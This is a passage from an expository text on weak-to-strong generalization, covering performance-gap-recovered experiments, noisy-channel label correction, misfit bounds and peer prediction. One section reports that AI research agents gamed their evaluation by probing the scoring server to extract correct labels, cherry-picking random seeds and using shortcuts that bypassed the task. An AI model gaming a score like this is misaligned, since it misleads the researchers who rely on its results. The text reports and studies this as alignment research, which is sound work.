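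Here the weak model is the *teacher* and the strong model is the *student*. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model, the teacher, on correct labels, then have it label new examples. These are the *weak labels*.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

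The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three accuracies on fresh examples:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

The PGR is 0.5 if the teacher is right 70% of the time, the student reaches 80%, and the ceiling is 90%. A student that copies its teacher exactly, including the errors, has a PGR of 0.

There is some reason to hope for more than 0, because the student may have learned to tell good code from bad during pretraining. In that case, the labels only have to indicate which of the student's many concepts to apply. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues where a poem counted as good if it mentioned the sun, even quite noisy labels would have been a strong hint.

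### Language questions, chess and chatbot preferences

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR from plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
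| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Passing the labels up a chain of larger and larger models |
| Predicting which of two chatbot responses people preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Training the student on the text of the responses first |

The third task had the poorest results, and it matters most for RLHF because it is the task a reward model performs. Extra training on the responses, without the preferences, raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

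The confidence reward had the largest effect. It adds a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's own predictions even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made small students slightly worse, presumably because they had less reason to be confident. The chain of models helped mainly with chess, bringing small gains on language questions and none on chatbot preferences.

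Training on weak labels also made the right answer easier to read from the student's activations. A linear probe fitted with correct labels was 72% accurate on the original student and 78% accurate after the student had trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

With unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly copies its teacher, and the PGR falls to 0. The gain therefore depends on the student fitting those labels imperfectly. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then dropped during its first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 on language questions and 0.05 on chatbot preferences, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

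Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they were copying some of the errors. Larger students copied fewer of them. Burns and colleagues thought their results might be too optimistic, because the students had learned to predict human writing, not the output of small language models, and may have been bad at imitating their teachers. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what a human overseer would say, which is what the human simulator in the vault does.

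The researchers also worried that the pretraining data already contained human answers to many of these questions. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to bring out. As a partial check, they used labels from AlexNet, an early image classifier, to train a network that had learned from unlabeled images. The network still did much better than AlexNet.

### Nine agents and a score to raise

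By 2026, researchers were using the problem to test whether AI systems can do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave it to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The models' main task was again to pick the better of two chat responses.

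Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about \$18,000. They worked a combined 800 hours, more than two people could work in a week.

Each agent had its own workspace and access to a shared forum for findings and a server that returned the PGR for any set of predictions. Each also got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions quickly settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score.

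Many of the agents' methods use the student to decide which weak labels to use. One keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the student's internal representations, for instance because similar examples have the same label, and it reached a PGR of 0.75. Another starts from contrast-consistent search and discounts the examples on which its probe and the teacher disagree, and it reached 0.93. A simpler method trains first on the half of the labels in which the teacher has the highest confidence, then on all of them in smaller steps, and it reached 0.68.

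### Undoing a garbling

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the weak label as the output of a noisy channel whose input is the correct label. In Blackwell's terms, the weak label is a garbling of the correct one, and the method is meant to undo the garbling. Processing the weak label alone can't do this, for the same reason that random flipping can't turn a 70% accurate signal into a 90% accurate one, so the missing information has to come from the student.

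The method works as follows:

1. **Ask the student first.** Before any training, the method asks the student which response is better, using several wordings and putting the responses in both orders. The student's average preference gives a prior probability $\pi_i$ that response A is the better one in example $i$.
2. **Describe each example.** A short list of numbers $f_i$ records the teacher's confidence, the strength of the student's preference, how much that preference varies between wordings, and whether the two agree.
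3. **Estimate the channel.** The teacher picks A with probability $T_i=\sigma(a\cdot f_i+a_0)$ if A is better and $F_i=\sigma(b\cdot f_i+b_0)$ if B is better, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the model of the overseer's choices. Overall, then, the teacher picks A with probability $\pi_iT_i+(1-\pi_i)F_i$. The method chooses the weights $a$, $a_0$, $b$ and $b_0$ that make the actual weak labels most probable.
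4. **Apply Bayes' rule.** If the teacher picked A, the probability that A really is better becomes
$$\frac{\pi_iT_i}{\pi_iT_i+(1-\pi_i)F_i}.$$
5. **Train and repeat.** The student trains on these probabilities, after some sharpening of the confident ones and softening of the rest. Its improved predictions then go into a new estimate of the channel, which gives new probabilities to train on. The method does this twice, and the finished student answers without the channel.

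It may seem impossible to estimate the teacher's error rates without correct labels, but a small example shows how it can work. Suppose the teacher picks the better response 70% of the time. The student gives A a probability of 0.9 in half of the examples and 0.1 in the other half, and these probabilities are accurate. If the two parties' errors are independent, the teacher picks A in 66% of the first group and 34% of the second. The unknown rates must therefore satisfy

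$$0.9\,T+0.1\,F=0.66,\qquad 0.1\,T+0.9\,F=0.34,$$

and the only solution is $T=0.7$ and $F=0.3$. When the student leans towards A, Bayes' rule then gives A a probability of 0.95 if the teacher also picked it and 0.79 if the teacher picked B. These are the figures from the bug example with independent errors.

The estimate of the teacher's accuracy, $T$, is reliable only if the student's prior is. Suppose the student is overconfident, so that its 0.9 should really be 0.7, and the teacher picks A in 58% of one group and 42% of the other. The same equations then give $T=0.6$, which underestimates the teacher's accuracy because of the student's overconfidence. The result also depends on how the teacher's label is related to the student's reading. If the label is a noisy copy of that reading, the method puts the teacher's accuracy at 81% and raises the probability of the shared answer from 0.9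 to 0.975 whenever the two agree. It should stay at 0.9, because the agreement adds no information.

Letting the error rates differ between examples makes the problem harder. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that if these rates can vary freely, identifying them requires at least three informative noisy labels per example. The agents' method has only one label per example, so it also relies on the student's prior and assumes that the error rates depend on only a few features. One of those features, whether the teacher and student agree, already depends on the teacher's label, so the fitted channel isn't strictly a table of error rates given the true label.

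### Beyond the task the agents trained on

Wen, Qiu and colleagues then applied two of the agents' ideas to checking mathematical solutions and computer programs, changing only the settings. The best idea had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human result for code. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

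A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but the full study identifies it as the noisy-channel method, which had scored 0.78, compared with the best method's 0.97.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues attribute the failure to the student's prior, which was too weak to correct many labels. If the student's probabilities in the small example were 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, chance errors in the teacher's two rates would distort the estimate of $T$ about six times as much. Even with a perfect estimate, the student's probabilities would never outweigh the teacher's label. In the trial, the student gave only a one-word choice between A and B, so letting it reason first might have produced a more useful prior.

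The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right and ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by which language model had written them. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best. Agents could also extract a correct label from the server by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen any of these exploits. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Limiting submissions suppressed the exploits only when the limit was very tight, around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work.

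The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they reached 0.97 partly by finding what worked on those particular test examples. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence that the ideas have some general value.

A more basic limit is that computing PGR requires the correct labels. An overseer without those labels can't use PGR to choose between methods, and she wouldn't find out if a method had made her model worse than she is. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks aside for a final test. A real overseer would have to choose a method using questions she can answer and hope that it also works on those she can't. The code and production results show how a method chosen this way can fail.

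### When the teacher labels unfamiliar data

In the OpenAI experiments, the teacher labelled the same kind of data that it had learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and then had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur. For 11 of the 19, the student performed worse than the teacher.

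On wildlife pictures from new camera locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period, the teacher was right 45.6% of the time on average and the student 46.8%. A student trained on correct labels reached 81.2%. The average PGR was 0.018, compared with about 0.6 for the same pair of models on ordinary photographs with no such shift.

Their remedy uses several teachers. The student first trains only on examples where all of them agree. It then trains on a weighted average of their labels, adjusting each teacher's weight as it learns. It usually ended up giving the most weight to the best teacher, even though it saw no correct labels. This raised the PGR on the three image collections to 0.16 with three teachers and 0.19 with more, which leaves most of the gap unrecovered.

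A shift doesn't always do this much damage. When the teacher had learned which chatbot responses were helpful and then had to judge which were harmless, plain training gave a PGR of 0.22, compared with 0.23 when the teacher had learned about harmlessness directly. The shifted version had three times as much training data, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied a subtler mismatch. In one of their four image collections, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land, and only 5% of the pictures break this pattern. A teacher can label most of these pictures correctly from the background alone. The researchers varied the share of exceptions separately in the teacher's training data and in the pictures it labelled for the student.

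If the teacher had learned from balanced data, the student gained more as the share of exceptions in its own data rose. If the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, the student gained when its pictures were equally unbalanced, and the gain shrank as they became more balanced. An overseer whose own experience was unrepresentative could therefore get worse results by collecting a more representative set of examples for the model. The likely reason is that a teacher trained on unbalanced data makes systematic errors on the exceptions, so adding more of them gives the student more chances to learn those errors.

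Liu and colleagues trained the student a second time, using only the examples it was most confident about and a milder penalty for disagreeing with the teacher. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher's data had been unbalanced, part of the benefit came from dropping many of the exceptions. Accuracy still rose for the group where it was lowest, by 21% in relative terms on the bird pictures and by 4% and 8% on two other collections.

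Many of these experiments benefit from balanced data, an advantage that is easy to overlook. Burns and colleagues roughly equalized the "yes" and "no" answers in their language questions, and the Anthropic study balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. An overseer can't balance her data this way without knowing the answers. Canavan and colleagues tested their methods on unbalanced data, such as computer commands of which 99% or even all were harmless. The methods did significantly worse than on balanced data.

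### How much the student owes its teacher

A high PGR doesn't show that the student learned much from the weak labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) includes a multiple-choice experiment in which the teacher was right 43.1% of the time and the student was right 73.8% of the time before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student's accuracy to 74.7%, and fine-tuning on correct labels raised it to 81.2%. Measured from the teacher's accuracy, the student's PGR was 0.83 after training on the weak labels, compared with 0.81 before fine-tuning.

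Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring improvement from the untrained student. By that measure, the same result is only 12% of the possible improvement. They also train a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether its answer is right, and keep only the labels the network rates most likely to be correct. Trained on those labels, the student in the example reached 80.9%, or 96% of the possible improvement. Across eight pairs of models, training on the filtered labels worked significantly better than training on correct labels in one case and was statistically indistinguishable from it in five.

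The filter has to be trained on correct labels, but these can come from questions other than the ones the student trains on. A filter trained on one set of multiple-choice questions can work on another, but it gets worse when the format changes, for instance from multiple choice to chess puzzles. It might therefore suit an overseer who can check some questions of the same kind as those she can't, but it helps little if her hard questions are unlike any she can check.

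Their results on competition mathematics raise a different doubt, because most of the student's improvement didn't depend on picking out the teacher's reliable answers. The teacher solved only about 4% of the test problems. The student started at 18.9% and rose to 26.6% with filtered labels, 27.4% with correct labels, and 26.0% with weak labels chosen without the filter. Some of the improvement may have come from practice at solving such problems.

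What the student already knows clearly affects how much it gains from weak labels. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the experiment with copies of two models saved at hundreds of points during their pretraining. The task was to judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of responses, and the teacher was a smaller model from the same family as the student. Roughly the first 15 of the 154 saved copies of Pythia-6.9B failed to beat their teacher. Later copies did increasingly well, until progress levelled off. Copies tended to gain more from weak labels when a linear probe could read the right answer more accurately from their activations. This fits the idea that weak labels mostly bring out concepts the student already has.

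A teacher that supplies more detail can hold the student back. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answers and learns to match the probability the teacher would give each next word. A student that succeeded completely would behave exactly like the teacher. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, found that students trained this way improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

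Their alternative compares the teacher before and after its own reinforcement learning to see which words that training made more or less likely. It then strengthens the part of the student's learning that lies in the direction of that change, whether the student is following the teacher or moving away from it. Students reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than with reinforcement learning alone, then surpassed the teacher. But an automatic check of whether each answer was right determined which way the student moved.

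## Why a student can beat its teacher, and when it cannot

A student that beats its teacher seems to violate the *data-processing inequality*, the rule that processing a signal cannot add information about the state behind it. A label that is right 70% of the time carries 0.082 units of mutual information about the correct answer, and nothing computed from that label alone can carry more. Yet if a student learns from such labels and is right 80% of the time, each of its answers carries 0.193 units.

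A student can beat its teacher because it uses more than the teacher's labels. When it answers a new question, it has no label from the teacher, but it can use the question itself and what it learned in pretraining. If the question is whether a program has a bug, an ideal reasoner who knows what counts as a bug could answer it from the code alone. The student may not know which task it is supposed to perform, and the teacher's labels help it find out.

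Suppose pretraining has given the student a thousand yes-or-no concepts that it can apply to any program, such as "has a bug" or "uses a database". The teacher is trying to teach it one of them. The teacher's labels are right 70% of the time, its errors are random, and the other 999 concepts are unrelated to the right one. Out of 300 labels, the right concept will match about 210 and each wrong concept about 150. The chance that any wrong concept matches more labels than the right one is below one in a thousand. The student therefore adopts the right concept and stops making mistakes, while its teacher is still wrong 30% of the time.

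The inequality does limit how much the labels can convey about the task. Identifying one concept out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, and each label supplies at most 0.119 bits, so no method could reliably identify the concept with fewer than about 84 labels. If the labels were all correct, the minimum would be about ten.

The student in this example would no longer beat its teacher if it had one more concept, "what the teacher would say". That concept matches all 300 labels, so the student would adopt it and copy every mistake. *Weak to strong generalization*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a successful student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, so they learn roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. But a strong enough student would eventually learn to predict the typos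 too.

### The misfit bound

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how much a student gains when it can't reproduce its teacher's labels. Write $f(x)$ for the correct score on input $x$, $w(x)$ for the teacher's score and $s(x)$ for the student's. Let $d(g,h)$ be the average of $(g(x)-h(x))^2$ over all inputs. The theorem has three assumptions:

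1. Of all the functions the student can express, it learns the one closest to the teacher's labels.
2. This set of functions is *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.
3. The set contains the truth, $f$.

The student's error is then at most the teacher's error minus their disagreement, which Charikar and colleagues call the *misfit*:

$$d(s,f)\le d(w,f)-d(s,w)$$

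The second assumption holds if training adjusts only a network's last linear layer, a common way to fine-tune.

To prove the bound, imagine moving the student a small fraction $t$ of the way from $s$ towards $f$. The result is still in the set, because the set is convex. It can't be closer to $w$ than $s$ is, because $s$ is already the closest member. Writing this out gives

$$t^2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)^2]-2t\,\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(f-s)]\ge 0.$$

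Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ shrink to zero leaves $\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(f-s)]\le 0$. Since $w-f$ is the difference between $w-s$ and $f-s$, it follows that

$$d(w,f)=d(w,s)+d(s,f)-2\,\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(f-s)]\ge d(w,s)+d(s,f).$$

This is a version of Pythagoras' theorem for a triangle whose angle at $s$ is at least a right angle.

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. For an example with these numbers, suppose the correct score is 1 for a program with a bug and 0 for one without. The programs come in families of five near-copies, either all buggy or all clean. The student can't tell the members of a family apart, so it gives them all the same score, and the closest it can get to the teacher is the average of the family's five labels. The teacher mislabels 20% of the programs, but its mistakes may be scattered, with one in every family,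 or clustered, with all five labels wrong in one family out of five.

| Teacher's mistakes | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Clustered | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Scattered in half the families, clustered in the rest | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

When the teacher's mistakes are scattered, the student scores a buggy family at 0.8 instead of 1, for a squared error of 0.04. Rounding its scores would make it right every time. The student copies all the mistakes when they are clustered. If it could tell the five programs apart, it could copy scattered mistakes too, which would reduce both its disagreement with the teacher and the guaranteed gain to 0.

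Disagreement also limits how large the gain can be. The square roots of the errors and the disagreement obey the triangle inequality, so if the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement between student and teacher is 0.08, the student's error is at least $(\sqrt{0.20}-\sqrt{0.08})^2\approx 0.027$. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for a loss that language models commonly use. The gain is at most a constant times the square root of the disagreement, and training tries to minimize that disagreement. The paper also shows that a student that imitates its teacher closely ends up about as badly calibrated as the teacher.

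### Disagreement can also mean a loss

An overseer can use the misfit bound to certify that a student has improved only if the third assumption holds, meaning that the student can express the truth. The overseer can measure disagreement without knowing any correct answers, but a student that can't express the truth may disagree with the teacher because the teacher is right.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example in which nobody could tell without correct labels whether the student is more accurate than its teacher. The teacher's labels contain a component that the student can't represent, so the student leaves it out, and the disagreement between them is 1. Leaving the component out raises the error by 1 if the component is correct, but lowers it by 3 if the component has the wrong sign. The inputs, the teacher's labels and the student's answers are the same in both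 cases.

When Charikar and colleagues had the better model teach the worse one, the disagreement matched the accuracy lost instead of the accuracy gained. The same thing happened when they pretrained both models on little data, because the larger network then learned the worse representation and was effectively the weaker model.

A version of the bound allows the student to miss the truth by a small amount $\varepsilon$, but adds an error term proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. This term can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small, because $\varepsilon=0.01$ has a square root of 0.1, which is more than the guaranteed gain of 0.08 in the example. In tests on predicting the properties of molecules, the gain was close to the disagreement, but the simple bound didn't hold exactly. For one property, Charikar and colleagues trained the same student on labels from eight teachers. The student's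 error was always somewhat higher than the teacher's error minus the disagreement, for instance 1.07 compared with 0.90. That difference was still useful for choosing a teacher, since the teacher with the smallest difference produced the best student, but calculating it requires knowing the teacher's true error.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to the cross-entropy loss used for classification. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student average several models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number of models grows.

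### Mistakes with correctly labelled neighbours

Unlike the student in the families example, a more realistic student can tell near-copies apart, but it still tends to treat similar inputs alike. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows when this tendency is enough for a student to correct its teacher's mistakes.

Their teacher is a crude rule for judging film reviews. It labels a review positive if the word "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label if they are tied. Here are three invented reviews with nearly the same meaning:

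- "After a horrible day, this film cheered me up." The rule wrongly labels it negative.
- "This film was an incredible end to a bad day." The rule correctly labels it positive.
- "This film rescued a rotten day." The rule doesn't label it.

A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule perfectly and learn nothing else. A student whose pretraining places similar meanings close together will struggle to call the first review negative and the second positive, as the teacher did. If most of the similar reviews have the right label, the student will call the first one positive. This is *pseudolabel correction*. It will probably also call the third one positive, although the teacher never labelled it, which is *coverage expansion*.

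The bound depends on how well the mislabelled inputs are connected to correctly labelled ones. Take any sizable group of correctly labelled inputs that a student could get right, and suppose it makes up a share $p$ of all such inputs. The data has *expansion* $c$ if the group's neighbours always include more than a share $cp$ of the mislabelled inputs. If the student gives neighbours the same label, and doesn't disagree with the teacher too often, then

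$$\text{student's error}\le\delta+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac32c\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate and $\delta$ is how often the student disagrees with the teacher. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give *most* inputs the same label as *most* of their neighbours.

In the families example with scattered mistakes, suppose that programs in the same family are neighbours. To copy the teacher's mistake in a family, the student would have to give all five programs the wrong label and so disagree with the teacher on four of them, whereas correcting the mistake means disagreeing on only one. The best-fitting student therefore disagrees with the teacher on 20% of programs. With $\alpha=\delta=0.2$ and $c$ close to 1, the bound is about 0.10, although the student's actual error is 0. With clustered mistakes, no mislabelled program has a correctly labelled neighbour,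 so $c=0$. The student can then copy all of the teacher's labels, and the bound is the teacher's own error of 0.20.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on real film reviews, using automatically generated paraphrases as neighbours. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model. The student's errors reported here are the worst from five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
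|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error on the reviews it labels | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bound on the student's error there | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error there | 4% | 35% |
| Student's actual error on unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones, as the bounds had suggested. The experiment covered only one small task, and measuring expansion required the correct labels. The measurement was also approximate, because finding the group with the worst expansion takes too much computation.

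### Random flips and systematic mistakes

Random mistakes are the easiest to overcome, because they shift averages in a predictable way. Suppose an overseer flags 40% of buggy programs and 10% of clean ones, and her mistakes are random within each group. A student that learned her most common label would call every program clean. But if the student knows the two rates, it can correct for them, just as an overseer who knows her own accuracy can recover a model's belief from its report. If she flags a share $r$ of a certain kind of program, the share with bugs is $(r-0.1)/0.3$. For example, if she flags a quarter of them, half have bugs. The student can also correct its training loss, using the same formula the overseer used to pay for honest forecasts when she could check them only against her own reading.

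The correction requires more data because the division also magnifies chance variation. If labels are right 70% of the time in both states, the divisor is 0.4, so the student needs $1/0.4^2\approx 6$ times as many labels to estimate a probability near ½ as precisely as it could with correct labels. It needs 25 times as many if the labels are right 60% of the time, and 2,500 times as many at 51%.

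More data doesn't help with systematic mistakes. Suppose the overseer has never heard of race conditions and labels every program that contains one as clean. She flags none of these programs, however many she labels. With the correction for 70% accuracy, the student would calculate a probability of $(0-0.3)/0.4=-0.75$. This impossible value shows that her mistakes aren't random flips. But the student would get the same value for programs that really are clean and that she always labels correctly, so it still can't distinguish the two kinds.

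Lang and colleagues point out that a weaker model's labels are systematic in this sense. The teacher is a fixed function of the input, so it is either always right or always wrong on any given input. Whether a student can correct the teacher's errors therefore depends on which inputs the teacher gets wrong, and is hard to predict from the average error rate alone.

### What makes a mistake hard to copy

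Theorists have recently looked for differences between the two models that would keep the student from learning the teacher's mistakes. Much of this work is on *linear regression*, in which a model predicts a score by multiplying each feature of an input by a weight and adding the results. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty for large weights, which makes the model less sensitive to noise in its training data.

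Such a penalty can halve the teacher's error in a simple example. Suppose the true weights have a variance of 1, and the teacher, trained without a penalty, has learned each with an added random error that also has a variance of 1. Given plenty of the teacher's labels and independent features of equal variance, a student with the right penalty learns half of each of the teacher's weights. Its average squared error per weight is ½, with ¼ from shrinking the true weight and ¼ from the remaining noise, compared with 1 for the teacher. If the teacher had already halved its weights, any further shrinking would increase the error.

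Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove the general result for large data sets with normally distributed features. A student trained by ordinary ridge regression can beat its teacher only if the teacher's penalty was too small. If the student also has fewer examples than features, its own penalty must lie within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works. A student whose penalty is lighter in the direction that matters for the task can beat even a teacher with the best possible ordinary penalty. Moniri and Hassani interpret this lighter penalty as the effect of good pretraining.

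A shortage of labels can also have the same effect as a penalty. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and student with identical features and the same training rule, which includes no penalty. With 1,000 features, 1,000 of the teacher's labels determine all its weights, so the student becomes an exact copy. With fewer labels, the student learns only part of what the teacher learned, mainly in the directions where inputs vary most. The student beats the teacher if those directions hold most of the signal and less of the teacher's noise. With too few labels, it may lose too much signal, and if inputs vary equally in every direction, it never beats the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that a 2025 study of large language models found a similar pattern, in which the student's advantage disappeared once it had too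 many of the teacher's labels.

A student that can copy its teacher perfectly can still outperform it. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) describes such a student, which also fits every label it receives. As the problem grows, the teacher's accuracy falls towards 50%, but with enough labels the student's accuracy approaches 100%. The correct answer depends on a single direction in the data, which the student's features emphasize more than the teacher's do. The teacher's labels contain a faint signal in that direction, while their errors are spread thinly over many other directions, so fitting the labels strengthens the signal more than any one error. The result depends on this favourable arrangement, and with too few labels the student also does no better than guessing.

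Pretraining may also give the student skills that the teacher lacks. Moniri and Hassani give the example of a conversation in an unfamiliar language. The teacher can pass on vocabulary and grammar, which are easy to learn but specific to that language. The student already has the harder skill of logical reasoning, which it learned elsewhere. In their model, the student takes a single training step on the teacher's labels and learns the easy skill while keeping the hard one. They warn that too much of this training could make the student forget the hard skill.

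*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) follows small neural networks through many training steps. The correct reward is a sum of one part per task, and each part depends on one direction in the input. Pretraining gives the student a small subspace that contains the target task's direction, but not the direction itself. If the subspace has $s$ dimensions, the student needs roughly $s^{3/2}$ of the teacher's labels, however many dimensions the whole input has. With 100 dimensions in the subspace and 10,000 in the input, that is about 1,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner that doesn't start with the subspace would need at least 10,000.

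This supports the idea that weak labels bring out what a student already knows. The theorem guarantees that the student can learn the target task from few labels without losing its other skills, if those skills occupy enough of the network. But the teacher must already have learned the task quite accurately, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will find the right direction more precisely than its teacher did.

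### An accurate teacher may be less useful

The most accurate teacher isn't always the best one if the location of the errors matters. In the families example, a teacher whose mistakes are scattered can be wrong 20% of the time and still produce a student that is always right after rounding. A teacher that is wrong only 10% of the time, but whose mistakes cover whole families, produces a student that is also wrong 10% of the time.

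Li and Cai prove this for students trained by linear methods with squared loss. In the simplest case, the student's error is the lowest error it could reach with correct labels, plus the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. The student does not learn the rest of the teacher's error. In one of their examples, two teachers each have an error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with the first and 6 with the second. For instance, suppose the student's lowest possible error is 2, and each teacher's error has one part of size 1 and another of size 4. The student's errors would be 3 and 6 if it could represent only the smaller part of the first teacher's error and only the larger part of the second's.

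The same problem arises when combining several teachers. Weighting them by their own accuracy, or by how their errors overlap, can be far from best for the student. Li and Cai show that even unlimited unlabelled data isn't enough in general to find the best weights, but a modest number of correct labels can be. With five teachers, the choice depends on at most four unknown numbers, however large the student's representation is. The expected loss from choosing badly falls in proportion to the number of correct labels.

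Their experiments use only artificial data, so they don't show how often accuracy and usefulness diverge in practice. The theory covers fine-tuning a whole network only as a linear approximation.

An overseer with a few correct labels can also use many weak ones to learn useful features, then train on the correct ones. *Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020) analyses this method. Under favourable conditions, quadrupling the number of correct labels cuts the avoidable error to about a quarter, where ordinary learning would only halve it. This typically requires the number of weak labels to grow with the square of the number of correct ones, and the same features must suit both kinds of label.

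### Would human mistakes be hard to learn?

In these theories, a student corrects its teacher's mistakes only if the mistakes are harder for it to represent or learn than the truth. The student may be unable to express the mistakes, may have to contradict many correct labels to copy them, or may have too few labels to learn them.

Some human mistakes probably meet this condition. When a tired rater clicks the wrong button, nothing about the program predicts the error, and the student can average it out. But an overseer who doesn't know about race conditions makes a mistake that a capable model can describe in a few words. Common misconceptions are even easier for the model to describe, because it has read text by many people who hold them. The overseer can never detect a perfect fake in the vault, so she gets every case of that kind wrong.

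The experiments with small language models as teachers don't settle the question, because those students had learned to predict people rather than their teachers. None of the theories has been tested on human errors. The LessWrong essay notes that human students often learn to guess what their teacher wants to hear, even when they aren't much more capable than the teacher.

It suggests treating each weak label as only partial evidence and limiting the labels' total influence, so that the student never has enough evidence to learn its teacher's mistakes in full. The proposal is informal, and the thousand-concept example suggests that the limit would be hard to set. Suppose an ideal student starts out thinking the labels are a million times more likely to be noisy reports of the truth than simply what the overseer would say. Reversing those odds takes about 23 labels on average if the student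 can predict her labels perfectly, and about 125 if it can predict only 80% of them. Finding the right concept among a thousand takes at least 84 labels, so an influence large enough to teach the task may be nearly enough to teach her mistakes.

The overseer can at least check how often the student disagrees with her. If it almost never disagrees, it can't be much more accurate than she is. If it often disagrees, she still needs some answers known to be correct to find out whether she or the student is right.

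## Scoring models by how well their answers predict one another

An overseer who has no answers known to be correct can still compare several models' answers with one another. *Peer prediction* is a family of rules that pay each person according to how their report relates to someone else's. Economists and computer scientists developed it to get honest reports from people, such as buyers rating a product, when nobody can check what they experienced.

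### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious rule, paying people whose reports match, can encourage lying. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) give an example in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Half of all products are good and half are poor. Buyers have a pleasant experience with 85% of the good products and 45% of the poor ones. A buyer who has had a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer's will be pleasant, and so is more likely to be paid for reporting a pleasant experience than for telling the truth.

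Miller and colleagues instead score each report by the prediction it implies. The overseer works out the probabilities that an honest buyer with the reported experience would assign to another buyer's possible reports, then uses a proper scoring rule to score those probabilities against what the other buyer actually reports. Under the logarithmic rule, a buyer who had a bad experience expects a score of about −0.69 for reporting it and about −0.75 for hiding it. Each buyer therefore does best by reporting honestly if the others do, so honesty is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

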